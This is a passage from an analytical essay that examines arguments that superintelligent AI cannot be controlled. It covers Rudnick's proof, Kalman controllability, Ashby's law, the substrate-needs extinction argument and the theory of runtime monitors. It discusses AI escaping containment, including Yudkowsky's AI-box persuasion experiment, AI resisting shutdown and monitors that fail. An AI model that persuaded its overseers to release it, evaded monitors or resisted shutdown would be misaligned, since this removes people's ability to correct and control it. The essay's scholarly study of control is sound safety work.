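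Yampolskiy cites a principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that anyone who designs a more intelligent agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. He also quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who think people may be able to select among possible consequences "by selecting among possible designs", which would be a form of control. Similarly, in physics, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can predict them in detail without running them.

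In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy say that the form of the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. They also ask how much predictability is enough. In the original paper, Yampolskiy had already acknowledged that people can make some predictions about the systems they design and use those predictions to make AI safer.

How much people need to predict to control a machine depends on what it can affect. A chess program that can only move pieces can do nothing worse than win. An AI that acts in the world is harder to control, and Yampolskiy discusses one that uses facts people don't know in strategies they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. He compares this to a remark he quotes, that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth. A tenth-century jailer would confiscate a prisoner's sword, but he might hand back her pistol because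 he wouldn't recognise it as a weapon. This seems the best reason to connect control with prediction, although the jailer only needs a rough idea of what the prisoner could do and doesn't need to know which of those things she will choose.

### Adaptive oversight

Haider recommends giving up on complete control and managing the risks instead. She wants systems that detect harmful behaviour before it escalates, and formal verification even where it can't guarantee correctness. She also mentions research on monitoring AIs while they run and having people assess the AIs' decisions and intervene. She calls this adaptive oversight and accepts that it will have a small error rate.

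Other authors describe much the same thing as control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls human oversight "a control and safety layer" within a larger system for managing risk, and says that overseers might include people trained to take over from an AI. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene if necessary. The purpose is to "substantially reduce" risks, so some may remain.

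Neither definition mentions full prediction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a proposal that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access comes closest to prediction, but an overseer can know what a machine is doing without knowing everything it will do.

Haider and these authors could therefore agree on what to build but disagree on whether to call it control. She carefully writes "complete control" in her definition, but is less careful when she calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable". Incorrigibility is the limit that matters most for her recommendation, because an AI that resists shutdown may resist its overseers too. The other four limits leave oversight largely intact.

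### Rudnick's ten steps

Rudnick's argument resembles the proof about prediction, except that it is about limiting a superintelligence. In shortened form, his ten steps are:

1. A superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than all humans.
2. Let x be a superintelligence.
3. A solution to the control problem lets whoever has it limit what x can do.
4. If humans solve the problem, at least one human can limit x.
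5. Whoever limits x is at least as intelligent as x.
6. Suppose humans have solved the problem. Then some human has limited x.
7. By step 5, this human is at least as intelligent as x.
8. By step 1, x is then not a superintelligence.
9. This contradicts step 2.
10. It is therefore logically impossible for humans to solve the control problem.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Rudnick himself gives a good reason to doubt the fifth. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* controls ants even though it is less intelligent than they are. It makes an infected ant climb a tree and bite into a leaf high up, then grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles and not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant without changing what the ant wants. In Bostrom's terms, this is capability control.

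Rudnick accepts that this refutes the general rule that nothing can limit a more intelligent agent. He replies that his premise is only about superintelligences, and that no fungus has been observed controlling one.

The restriction makes the circularity of the argument easy to see. If I(y) is the intelligence of y, premise 5 is

Limits(y, x) → I(y) ≥ I(x)

A conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, which reverses the two parts and negates both:

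I(y) < I(x) → ¬Limits(y, x)

In words, nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one. Together with premise 1, this implies the conclusion in a single step, so the argument doesn't need to assume that humans have solved the problem.

The restriction also leaves the premise without the evidence for the general rule. That evidence included examples such as one Yampolskiy quotes, that humans control tigers because we are smarter, not because we are stronger. The ants show that the general rule is false. The restricted rule may still be true, but it needs new support, and nobody can test it until superintelligences exist.

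Rudnick says that his argument relies on definitions and needs no investigation of the world. However, he defines a superintelligence by how well it performs cognitive tasks, without mentioning who can limit it. He recognises that premise 5 isn't obvious and offers independent reasons for it.

### Playing chess against the world

To explain how the premise could be true, he first suggests that there might be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equal can impose limits, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. He admits that the true answer is unknown.

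Rudnick's second reason is an experiment by Yudkowsky, who played an AI in a box while another person played its gatekeeper. They communicated only by text, and the gatekeeper would get $10 for keeping the AI inside. Yudkowsky played twice, and the gatekeeper let him out both times. Yudkowsky has not explained how he did it. Rudnick infers that a superintelligence could escape too, since it can do whatever a human can.

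The experiment is a good warning against relying on a gatekeeper who can open the box. But premise 5 requires a controller to be at least as intelligent as the AI, and these gatekeepers were presumably about as intelligent as Yudkowsky. Their failure suggests that equal intelligence isn't enough to keep someone in a box, but it doesn't show that equal intelligence is necessary. A box that the gatekeeper couldn't open might have held even if he had been easier to persuade.

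The third reason is an analogy with chess. Rudnick says a person can't win a fair game against AlphaZero because the result depends only on the players' intelligence at chess. She might win by cheating, for instance by taking days over each move while AlphaZero has only minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. He then extends the analogy to the whole world, where the only rules are the laws of physics. Neither people nor superintelligences can break these laws, so he concludes that the result again depends only on intelligence.

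But the laws of physics allow everything he counts as cheating. They allow people to prepare for years, use other computers and decide what their opponent starts with. A beginner who knows the basic checkmates can beat AlphaZero if it has only a king and the beginner has a king, a queen and two rooks. A fair game of chess depends on skill alone because both sides start with the same pieces, but no law of physics requires people to start on equal terms with an AI they build.

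The analogy does support the weaker conclusion that a much better player can often overcome a moderate disadvantage, and people may not know how large their own advantage has to be. Like the jailer with the pistol, they may also be wrong about which pieces the machine has. Yampolskiy quotes a more cautious statement by Everitt and Hutter that people may have almost no chance of controlling a far more intelligent machine if it is trying to escape. Whether it tries depends on its goals, and they point out that its designers choose these.

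### Goals given before superintelligence

Rudnick considers this possibility as an objection to premise 5. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that people might start with a "seed AI", a program that improves itself step by step until it is superintelligent, and give it a goal while it is still no more intelligent than people are. They think the AI would keep this goal. Gandhi didn't want to kill people, so he would have refused to press a button that made him want to. Similarly, an AI that cared about human happiness would refuse to rewrite itself to care about something else. If this works, people can limit a superintelligence without being as intelligent as it is. Rudnick also considers a superintelligence that consents to the limits people propose.

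Rudnick replies that neither case is *significant* control. He counts a limitation as significant only if it wouldn't have occurred without human intervention and it lasts as long as the superintelligence does. The first condition excludes the speed of light, which restricts what any machine can affect regardless of what people do. He argues that the second excludes goals that people give an AI in advance, because only the AI's own motivation keeps them in place. That motivation could change, just as a brain injury might have changed Gandhi's moral judgement. For example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the AI's memory. An AI that has consented to a limit can also withdraw its consent.

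The second condition is ambiguous. If the limitation only has to last, then a goal that happens to last counts as significant control. Rudnick shows that the goal might change, but it also might not. He claims that humans cannot control a superintelligence in any possible world, so one possible world in which the goal lasts is enough to refute him.

In other places Rudnick requires people to *know* that the limitation will last. Goals given in advance then fail the test, but so does everything else, because cosmic rays can hit a machine however intelligent its controller is. Even the "super-superintelligence" that Rudnick thinks could limit an ordinary superintelligence would not significantly control it by this standard. Premise 5 would be true only because nobody significantly controls a superintelligence, and intelligence would be irrelevant.

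Engineers can make flipped bits much less of a danger by storing several copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption before the next check, and the copies fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. This is still not certainty, and Rudnick is right that a limitation which could fail before the AI does hasn't completely removed the threat. But a car's brakes can also fail before the car does, and drivers have significant control over their cars.

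A better point in his reply is that someone who throws a ball largely determines where it lands but can't change her mind while it is in the air. People who give a seed AI its goal may be in the same position once it is superintelligent. Rudnick borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who imagine that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, including their acceptance of slavery. Its goal might have lasted as long as the machine, and so met both of his conditions, but later generations would have had no way to correct it. The Greeks would have had control in the sense implied by Bostrom's statement of the problem, which is getting a superintelligence that realises its sponsor's goals. They would not have had it if control includes being able to change those goals later. That would have required a machine that went on responding to people, which a more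 durable goal would not have given them.

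## Control by feedback in engineering and in the "limits to control" argument

A machine that keeps responding works by feedback, measuring what has happened and adjusting what it does next. Engineers have a mathematical theory of such machines, and Yampolskiy draws on it for support. He quotes the control theorist Edwin Chong, who traces the AI control problem to "the lack of controllability of machines". Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists the uncontrollability of dynamical systems among the impossibility results of interest to AI researchers and marks it as proven. But "controllable" has an exact meaning in engineering, and some systems that don't meet the definition are easy to keep safe.

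### Kalman's definition

The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined controllability in about 1960. A system has a state, which is a list of numbers such as the position and speed of a lift, and an input that the engineer chooses at every moment, such as the force of the motor. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can take it from the first to the second in a finite time.

Linear systems have a simple test. They obey the equation

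x' = Ax + Bu

where x is the state, x' is its rate of change, u is the input, and A and B are matrices, or tables of numbers. If the state consists of n numbers, the system is controllable exactly if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B contains the directions in which the input pushes the state, AB the directions in which the system then carries that push, and so on.

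Here is a system that fails the test:

x₁' = −x₁
x₂' = x₂ + u

The input affects only x₂ directly, so B is the column (0, 1). Because x₂ has no influence on x₁, AB is also (0, 1). The two columns are identical, so the rank is 1, and controllability requires a rank of 2. If x₁ is 10, no input can raise it to 20 or even hold it at 10.

But suppose the engineer only wants both numbers to be close to zero. She can ignore x₁, which falls by itself from 10 to about 0.07 in five seconds. Without control, x₂ would grow from 10 to about 1,484 in the same time, so she measures it continuously and sets u = −2x₂. The second equation becomes x₂' = −x₂, and x₂ shrinks at the same rate as x₁.

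Engineers have separate terms for these different aims:

| Question about the example | Term | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the input take the system from any state to any other? | Controllability | No |
| Can feedback bring the system towards zero from any state? | Stabilisability | Yes |
| Can the input give x₂ any value? | Output controllability, with x₂ as the output | Yes |
| Can feedback keep both numbers between −1 and 1 if they start there? | Keeping the system inside a safe set | Yes |

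A linear system is stabilisable if and only if every part that the input can't affect decays to zero by itself. If the first equation were x₁' = x₁, the system would be neither controllable nor stabilisable, because x₁ would grow whatever the input.

Brcic and Yampolskiy say that "control" usually means output controllability, which isn't sufficient for safety because people often make unsafe choices. They define safety as staying within a desired set of states (the last row of the table). By that definition, the example can be safe even though it is uncontrollable in Kalman's sense.

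A system can also pass the rank test and still get out of the engineer's control, because the test puts no limit on the size of the input. Taken alone, x₂ passes the test, but if her motor can only supply values of u between −1 and 1, and x₂ has already reached 2, then x₂ grows by at least 1 per second whatever she does.

To show that people can't keep an AI safe, an uncontrollability result would therefore have to establish that the part nobody can influence grows and that its growth is dangerous. The theorems in the survey don't prove this about AI. Chong described the AI problem as one of "controlling controllers", not very different in principle from the problems in control textbooks, and thought it plausible that his colleagues could help solve it.

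The survey's remark that state controllability is impossible without observability (the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs) is wrong as stated. A trolley that goes wherever its motor pushes it passes Kalman's test for controllability even if it has no sensors. The two properties are duals, but this means only that testing a system for one is the same as testing a different system, with the matrices transposed, for the other. The remark has some practical truth, since an engineer who can't measure x₂ can't use the rule u = −2x₂.

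*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits the example well. Under this definition, people are in control if they can choose realistic goals and dependably reach them, provided that success was not "a foregone conclusion". Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever people do. Similarly, the engineer doesn't control x₁, and she doesn't need to.

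### How many responses a regulator needs

Ross Ashby, who later proved with Conant the theorem about regulators and models, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in.

Suppose a caretaker finds a dial at a random position from 0 to 5 every morning, and position 0 comes after position 5. If he can turn the dial forward by any number of places, he can always bring it to 0. If he can only leave it alone or turn it forward by three places, the best he can do is to leave it at 0, 1 and 2 and turn it at 3, 4 and 5. The dial then always ends up at 0, 1 or 2. Six disturbances divided by two responses leave three outcomes, and in general

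number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The law holds if the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, as it does with the dial. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark it as proven for a regulator with perfect information and infinite speed. A real regulator measures imperfectly and reacts late, so it can do worse than the limit set by the law but never better.

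Chin and colleagues apply the law to people who have to deal with AI. Their examples include courts flooded with fake evidence and journals flooded with fake papers. An editor who can check twenty submissions a week may lose control of her journal when two thousand arrive, even if each is a poor forgery.

People may need fewer responses than a superintelligence has possible actions, for two reasons. First, the goal may be coarse. If the caretaker's employer is content with 0, 1 or 2, two responses are enough. Second, the law's condition may fail, as it does when a roof meets every possible pattern of raindrops with the same response and the floor stays dry every time. This second reason applies less to a superintelligence that, unlike rain, searches for weaknesses in whatever is meant to control it.

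The Conant and Ashby theorem is about which response a regulator gives to which state. Among the regulators that achieve the best possible result, the simplest always respond to the same state in the same way, so their response r is a function of the state s:

r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call this function a model. Mathematically, the regulator is an image of the system under a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure but may merge different states into one. The caretaker's rule is a model of this kind because it merges six positions into two groups, "leave it" and "turn it". He doesn't need to know what moves the dial at night.

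The theorem covers only optimal regulators, as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, and the caretaker may not need to be optimal. If any reading except 5 is acceptable, the caretaker can ignore the dial until it shows 5 and then turn it by three places. Chin and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a decision-maker must have a good model of its surroundings, including how the effects of its actions will develop over time. That is sensible advice for a government or a company, but the theorem requires much less.

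### Control as a loop that has to keep working

Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as influence towards the states one desires, which is more general than Kalman's definition. To control system B, system A has to be able to get B into G, the set of states A wants, but doesn't have to be able to get B into any other state. The definition doesn't specify whether B has to stay in G, for how long, or how reliably.

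In *The Control Problem* (2023), Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the forum summary of Yampolskiy's paper, starts from this definition and adds what it leaves out. He credits the technical argument to his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher. They describe control as a continuous loop of five steps, and Ellen asks about possible limits at each step.

| Step | Examples of the limits |
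|---|---|
| Detect what is happening | Sensors are local, and noise hides weak signals |
| Model the surroundings | The world is more complex than a model inside the machine |
| Simulate how effects will spread | In chaotic processes, tiny errors grow into large ones |
| Compare the effects with reference values | Someone has to choose the values and weigh them against each other |
| Correct the effects | The correction comes late and acts only locally |

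Here the AI is the controller. System A is a control loop inside the machinery, system B is the machinery together with its effects on the world, and G contains the states in which people survive. So the argument applies even to an AI whose goal is to protect people. If the argument is correct, giving a machine good values is not enough to ensure that people survive.

Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, which is a better question than whether control can be complete. He doesn't demand certainty either, and calls an AI uncontainable if nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that its chance of killing all humans in the long term stays below some acceptable percentage. Haider and Rudnick's standards are much stricter.

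His definition of general AI, however, is narrow. It covers only "self-sufficient learning machinery", which operates, maintains and reproduces its own parts without human help. A fully automated economy would qualify, but a highly intelligent program that depends on human technicians for its chips would not.

### Nine steps to extinction

The clearest statement of the argument is by Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, who wrote it with Ellen's help but didn't commit himself to the conclusion. In shortened form, it goes like this:

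1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that it can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its new parts will act in ways that favour growth more than the machinery intended.
4. Natural selection favours these parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. To preserve its goals against this pressure, the machinery would need more control than any system can have.
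6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace the others.
7. The physical needs of machines and of living things are incompatible.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machinery will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals it had at first.

Ellen and Landry call this process substrate-needs convergence, because a machine's needs depend on its substrate, the material it is made of. Making chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, which would burn people, and computers run best in cold that would freeze people. Parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help such parts survive become more common, and the surroundings gradually become unfit for people, even if nobody intends to kill them.

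Steps 1 and 2 are true of any machine, and of any person. Let E be the set of all the machinery's effects, C the set of effects that its control loop can detect and correct, and H the set of effects that would eventually kill everyone. The first two steps show that C does not contain all of E:

E ⊄ C

The conclusion requires that C does not contain all of H:

H ⊄ C

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. Ellen says the control signals would be a tiny fraction of all the physical signals in the surroundings, but the same is true of a thermostat in a room full of air molecules. The loop can miss any number of effects if they die away, as x₁ does in the example.

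The claims about selection are an attempt to fill this gap. Among the effects that the loop misses, those that help components survive and multiply grow. In engineering terms, some part of the system that the input can't affect would grow (x₁' = x₁) rather than decay (x₁' = −x₁). Ellen adds that error correction makes this worse, because it removes the variants it can detect and leaves less competition for those it can't. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in much the same way.

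I think this is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it is not a proof. It explains how a harmful effect might start to spread unnoticed, but not why it must remain unnoticed as it grows. A resistant infection, for example, usually gives the patient a fever. Petillo compares the growth-oriented parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. He says that whether an AI would do this better or worse than an immune system is a question about likelihood, which he leaves aside.

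### What the critics said

Petillo and several commenters agreed that step 5 is the main crux. He makes it plausible by comparing two physical systems. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so physicists can predict the pressure. When three bodies orbit each other, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Step 5 is more plausible if the world is like the three bodies, but Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post.

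When a reader asked where the proof was, a defender of the argument asked for patience, replying that people might not recognise it as a proof because it relied on an unfamiliar analytical language. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project description on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that nobody has constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability from empirically sound premises, and the project aimed to find one. HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, the page for a 2025 meeting on the subject, listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Anders Sandberg, who collaborated on the project, and two colleagues.

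A commenter called Mitchell offered two counterexamples. Mitchell asked why people couldn't train a machine civilisation to keep off the Earth, given that they can toilet-train an infant, and pointed out that most Hindus in India don't eat cows, although cows are edible and less intelligent than people. Ellen replied that infants evolved to listen to adults and depend on them, and that an infant's accidents don't end civilisation. On the second example, Ellen said that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short for human evolution, and that cows need nearly the same environment as people. Ellen added that self-restraint among the machines would have to be virtually universal, because a few exceptions could keep multiplying.

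Landry estimates that the machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years, not the 4,000 in the earlier point. Ellen attributes the difference to the speed of reproduction, since factories can reproduce hardware in days or months, while people take decades. Mitchell also made a more general objection, which is harder to answer. He argued that whether a mind can manage such pressures is contingent, and that one could surely describe toy worlds in which some minds succeed. The argument might therefore show that building such machinery is unwise, but not that controlling it is logically impossible. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development, which is fair but is a different conclusion from logical impossibility.

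Other critics doubted that small errors have to accumulate. One argued under Petillo's post that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by spending extra resources on backups, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. The defenders conceded that error correction works well for individual bits, as does redundancy in aircraft. But they said that the code in an aircraft doesn't keep rewriting itself, while a learning machine changes in ways that its original safeguards weren't designed to handle. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a machine that keeps changing under fixed safeguards, such as a proof checker that it isn't allowed to rewrite.

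One of the defenders gave the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, after two earlier crashes had already led to stricter controls. Perhaps a distracted worker had forgotten some bolts. The accident shows that control can fail where nobody thought to look. However, the crew landed the aircraft, nobody died, and the American regulator grounded similar aircraft for inspection, so the larger control loop detected the error and corrected it. A loop can correct errors this way only if the first failure leaves someone alive to respond.

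Another reader suggested that an AI that really cared about people would foresee the danger and shut itself down, like a kind villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf. Landry objected that this assumes the AI can go on caring about people, which is the point in dispute. Petillo thought the timing mattered. An AI still in the laboratory might only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea, but once its parts had spread around the world, an attempt to shut down might favor the parts that were hardest to switch off.

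Petillo also asked whether the argument would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of an advanced AI. The answer was that it would not, or only to a limited extent, unless the creatures moved their minds onto machines. The argument therefore depends largely on step 7, and the danger in it comes from what the machinery is made of, not from its intelligence. Mitchell had doubted that the different needs would lead to conflict, since machines could operate elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that some of them would stay on Earth.

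### All relevant effects and unlimited time

The conclusion depends on two requirements that aren't in Kalman's definition. The control loop has to catch every effect that could become lethal, and it has to keep doing so indefinitely.

The first demand would be easier to meet if the loop could check results instead of causes. *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines AI safety as keeping the surroundings within the range humans need to survive. That range is a coarse safe set. In principle, a loop could measure the air, the water and the temperature without tracing each change to the component that caused it. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because the machinery would also need innumerable other conditions, and selection would favour these in ways that its control loop couldn't detect and correct. A defender on Petillo's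 page asks how anyone could know that a model includes everything relevant.

The ozone layer is an example of a feedback loop that left out a relevant effect until people corrected it in time. Manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930 without considering the upper atmosphere. Chemists published a warning more than forty years later, in 1974, researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987. Petillo answers such examples by arguing that people protect their environment because they would die without it, and that machines have no such reason. An AI with the right values would have a reason to protect that environment, but according to step 5 it can't keep those values, so the example can't settle the matter.

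The second demand concerns the long term, which *Limits to Control* defines as "into perpetuity" in theory and hundreds of years in practice. Ellen's practical period is decades to centuries. Taken literally, perpetuity makes the conclusion too easy to reach, because the sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years, and nobody can guarantee that people will survive here forever even without advanced AI. When a reader objected that everything possible happens in infinite time, Petillo replied that the argument doesn't assume infinite time.

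In that case it needs a rate. Suppose that some harmful effect is beyond the reach of any control loop, that it starts at a thousandth of the lethal level, and that it grows continuously at a rate g per year. It becomes lethal after

ln(1000) / g years

At 5% a year, this takes about 138 years. At 1%, it takes about 691, which is longer than Landry's estimate. Landry and Ellen give reasons to expect fast growth, such as standard hardware and ready-made code, but don't derive a rate from them. A loop that slowed the effect from 5% to 0.1% a year without stopping it would fail by the standard of perpetuity, but it would give people nearly 7,000 years instead of 138.

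## Oversight of a system while it runs

People can also correct a machine from outside. They can watch it as it runs, or have a separate program watch it, and step in when something is about to go wrong. Control in this sense doesn't require knowing beforehand how a run will go, but it does require noticing trouble in time and being able to intervene.

Programs that watch other programs as they run are called runtime monitors. Computer security has a precise theory of what they can prevent, and most of it is older than the impossibility proofs about AI.

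### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that refuse access to files. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take, not on later steps or on what the program would have done with a different input.

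One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", in which it allows everything, and changes to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it ends the run if the program tries to send a message and allows everything else.

Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

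1. Each run either obeys or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of what happens in other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

Let e be a run that breaks the rule, e[..i] its first i steps, and t any way in which the run might continue from there. The last two conditions then amount to

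∃i ∀t Breaks(e[..i] followed by t)

If a run breaks the rule, there is a step after which nothing can undo the violation. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, whether or not what it forbids is dangerous.

Suppose a monitor watches the program that runs an insulin pump. "Never deliver more than 10 units in an hour" is a safety property, because an overdose happens at a definite moment and nothing the pump does later can undo it. "The patient gets her insulin eventually" is not a safety property, because however long she has waited, the pump might still deliver it. "Nobody can work out her dose from the pump's radio signals" is not one either, because whether a signal reveals the dose depends on which signals the pump would have sent with other doses, not just on the run being watched.

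The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, a monitor that can only switch the pump off can't enforce "never leave the patient without insulin for more than six hours". To enforce a rule, a monitor must be able to prevent the step that would break it. It must also receive correct information about every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor.

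A monitor of this kind gives people a veto, but it can't make a system do anything useful. In Schneider's example, a customer has just paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two alternatives. The first is to check a program before it runs and accept or reject it. The second is to rewrite the program before it runs so that it can't break a given rule. The rewriter must produce a compliant version of every program, and if a program already complied, the new version must be equivalent to the original.

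| Method | A rule it can enforce | A rule it can't enforce exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never writes to the boot sector |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to the boot sector | The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | The program halts on at least one input |

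The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write to it is as hard as solving the halting problem, so no checker can exactly enforce a rule against doing so. A monitor only has to look one step ahead as the program runs and intervene if the next step is forbidden. In general, if a program breaks a rule of this kind, a long enough search through its possible runs will find the violation, but if it obeys the rule, the search may never end. A checker needs an answer even then, while a monitor has to act only when the program is about to break the rule.

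A monitor can also enforce anything that a checker can, because it can run the check as soon as the program starts. But Hamlen and colleagues don't conclude that monitoring is always preferable, because it slows programs down and may reveal a violation only after hours of work that somebody then has to undo.

The secret file is an example of what rewriting adds. To enforce the rule, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have done if the file had not existed. A rewriter can instead change the program so that any list of files it receives leaves out the secret one, without anyone having to find out whether the program would have reacted to it. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can.

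No rewriter can enforce the last rule in the table if the new version of an obedient program has to halt on the same inputs as the old one. Such a rewriter would let people decide whether an arbitrary program halts on any input, and no algorithm can do that.

### A monitor for HaltHarm

HaltHarm, the program in the containment proof, runs another program T on an input I and calls HarmHumans() if T halts. Suppose we add a monitor whose only rule is that no program may call HarmHumans(). If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the call, the monitor blocks it, and nobody is harmed. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the call.

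The monitor doesn't decide in advance which of these will happen. If there has been no call after a year, we still don't know whether T will halt, but we don't need to. Programs that never call HarmHumans() run as they would without the monitor.

The same monitor works for every program and every input. If M(p) is the program p with the monitor M watching it, then

∃M ∀p ∀x (M(p) does no harm on x, and if p does no harm on x, M(p) does the same as p)

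The quantifiers are in the same order as in ∃A ∀p ∀x Right(A, p, x), which the containment theorem refutes. A procedure that only has to prevent the harm exists, so the requirement to give a verdict is what makes the containment problem unsolvable.

Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that the monitor's job is easy only because of how they described harm. They assume that the machine's language contains "at least one explicit operation" that harms humans. This assumption is fine in an impossibility proof, because if nobody can predict in general whether a program will carry out one clearly marked harmful command, unmarked harm won't be any easier to predict. But the assumption makes the monitor's success much less impressive, since a real monitor would have to recognise harm without the label.

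### What the monitor has to recognise

Real programming languages have no HarmHumans() command. A program that runs a chemical plant opens and closes valves, and whether opening valve 12 harms anybody depends on what is in the pipe. Even the simple rule about messages requires detailed knowledge of the system. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside its code, and that whoever writes the rule has to identify them all.

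People can at least improve their rules as they learn. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all their rules, so the plant's engineers can add a monitor for valve 12 without redesigning the others. However, this doesn't help with a danger they discover only through a disaster.

The monitor must also recognise the harm in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. Each program signals when it has finished, and the service then lends the resource to another program. The rule is that this signal must be true. If a program uses the resource again after sending the signal, a monitor can recognise that the signal was false, but by then another program may already be using the resource. Hamlen and colleagues use this example to correct the earlier theory, which had counted the rule as enforceable because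 every violation shows up eventually.

Harm can also come from many steps that each look harmless. If the insulin pump delivers one unit every five minutes, the patient gets 12 units in an hour, two more than the limit. A monitor that checks each dose separately would miss this. But the total passes the limit at a definite step, as it would with a single large dose, and Schneider's monitors have memory, so one of them can add up the doses and block the eleventh.

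A monitor can handle harm that builds up gradually, as long as somebody knows what to track. In 1930, a monitor in a refrigerator factory would not have kept a running total of the chlorofluorocarbons released, because nobody knew they would damage the ozone layer.

People can partly make up for their ignorance with stricter rules. If obeying rule P′ guarantees obeying rule P, a monitor that enforces P′ also enforces P, although it may block many harmless actions too. Let H be the set of harmful actions and B the set of actions that the monitor blocks. To keep people safe, the monitor needs

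H ⊆ B

The monitor can block all harmful actions by blocking everything, but this makes the system useless. If we require B = H, so that the monitor blocks all harmful actions and no others, we are again setting a perfect standard. Meeting it takes perfect knowledge of which actions are harmful, which depends mostly on facts about physical things such as valves, insulin and the atmosphere, and little on the halting problem.

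### Whether a robot will always obey

van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, appear to rule out even this kind of oversight. They consider an observer who can read a robot's program and watch the robot at work. They ask whether the observer can always tell if the robot "will always obey" a given set of legal or ethical rules, and answer that in general she can't.

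Their first theorem is about robots with unlimited memory, which repeatedly sense their surroundings, plan and act. The proof uses a robot that behaves well while running 100 steps of some Turing machine in the background during every cycle. If the Turing machine ever halts, the robot switches to a different way of acting, which sometimes breaks the rules. The robot therefore always obeys the rules if and only if the Turing machine never halts, and no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it halts. The robot does in effect what HaltHarm does, and the same remedy applies, since a monitor can let the robot work and block the first forbidden action, whether or not the switch ever happens.

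The second result is a more serious problem for monitors, because it doesn't rely on unlimited memory and concerns a single action. Robot A is about to send an instruction to robot B, and the observer's module must determine whether the instruction complies with the rules. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that no deterministic module, even a non-algorithmic one, can feasibly do this for all robots.

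However, the module's task differs from a monitor's. It must use the robots' programs and data to predict what A will send. Robots may also use the module, so A could get the module's verdict on its own instruction and then do the opposite, like the program D in Turing's proof. The module must also answer yes or no every time and can't answer "I don't know".

A monitor in Schneider's sense can wait until A has composed the instruction, then read it before letting it through. A can no longer falsify the verdict, because the instruction is already written and the monitor will also read any other that A composes. In one of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's examples, B faces a moral dilemma in which it should go left, and it would be unethical of A to tell it to go right. A monitor that can read "go right" can block the message. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume that the observer can judge whether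 an action satisfies the rules, and they don't say that recognising unethical instructions is the hard part.

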